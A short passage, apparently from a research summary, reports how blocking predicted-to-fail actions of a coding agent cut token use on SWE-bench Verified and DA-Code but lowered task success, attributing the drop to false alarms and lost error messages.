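Blocking also reduced token use by 14% on SWE-bench Verified and 19% on DA-Code, a set of data-science tasks, but the agent solved fewer tasks on both benchmarks.

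On SWE-bench Verified, the system blocked 72% of the actions that would have failed and 14% of those that would have worked. Because most actions work, about two in five blocked actions would have worked. Grotov and Malykh attribute the lower success rate to these false alarms and to new plans that did not solve the problem. Blocking an action that would fail also keeps the agent from seeing the error message, which can tell it what to fix.
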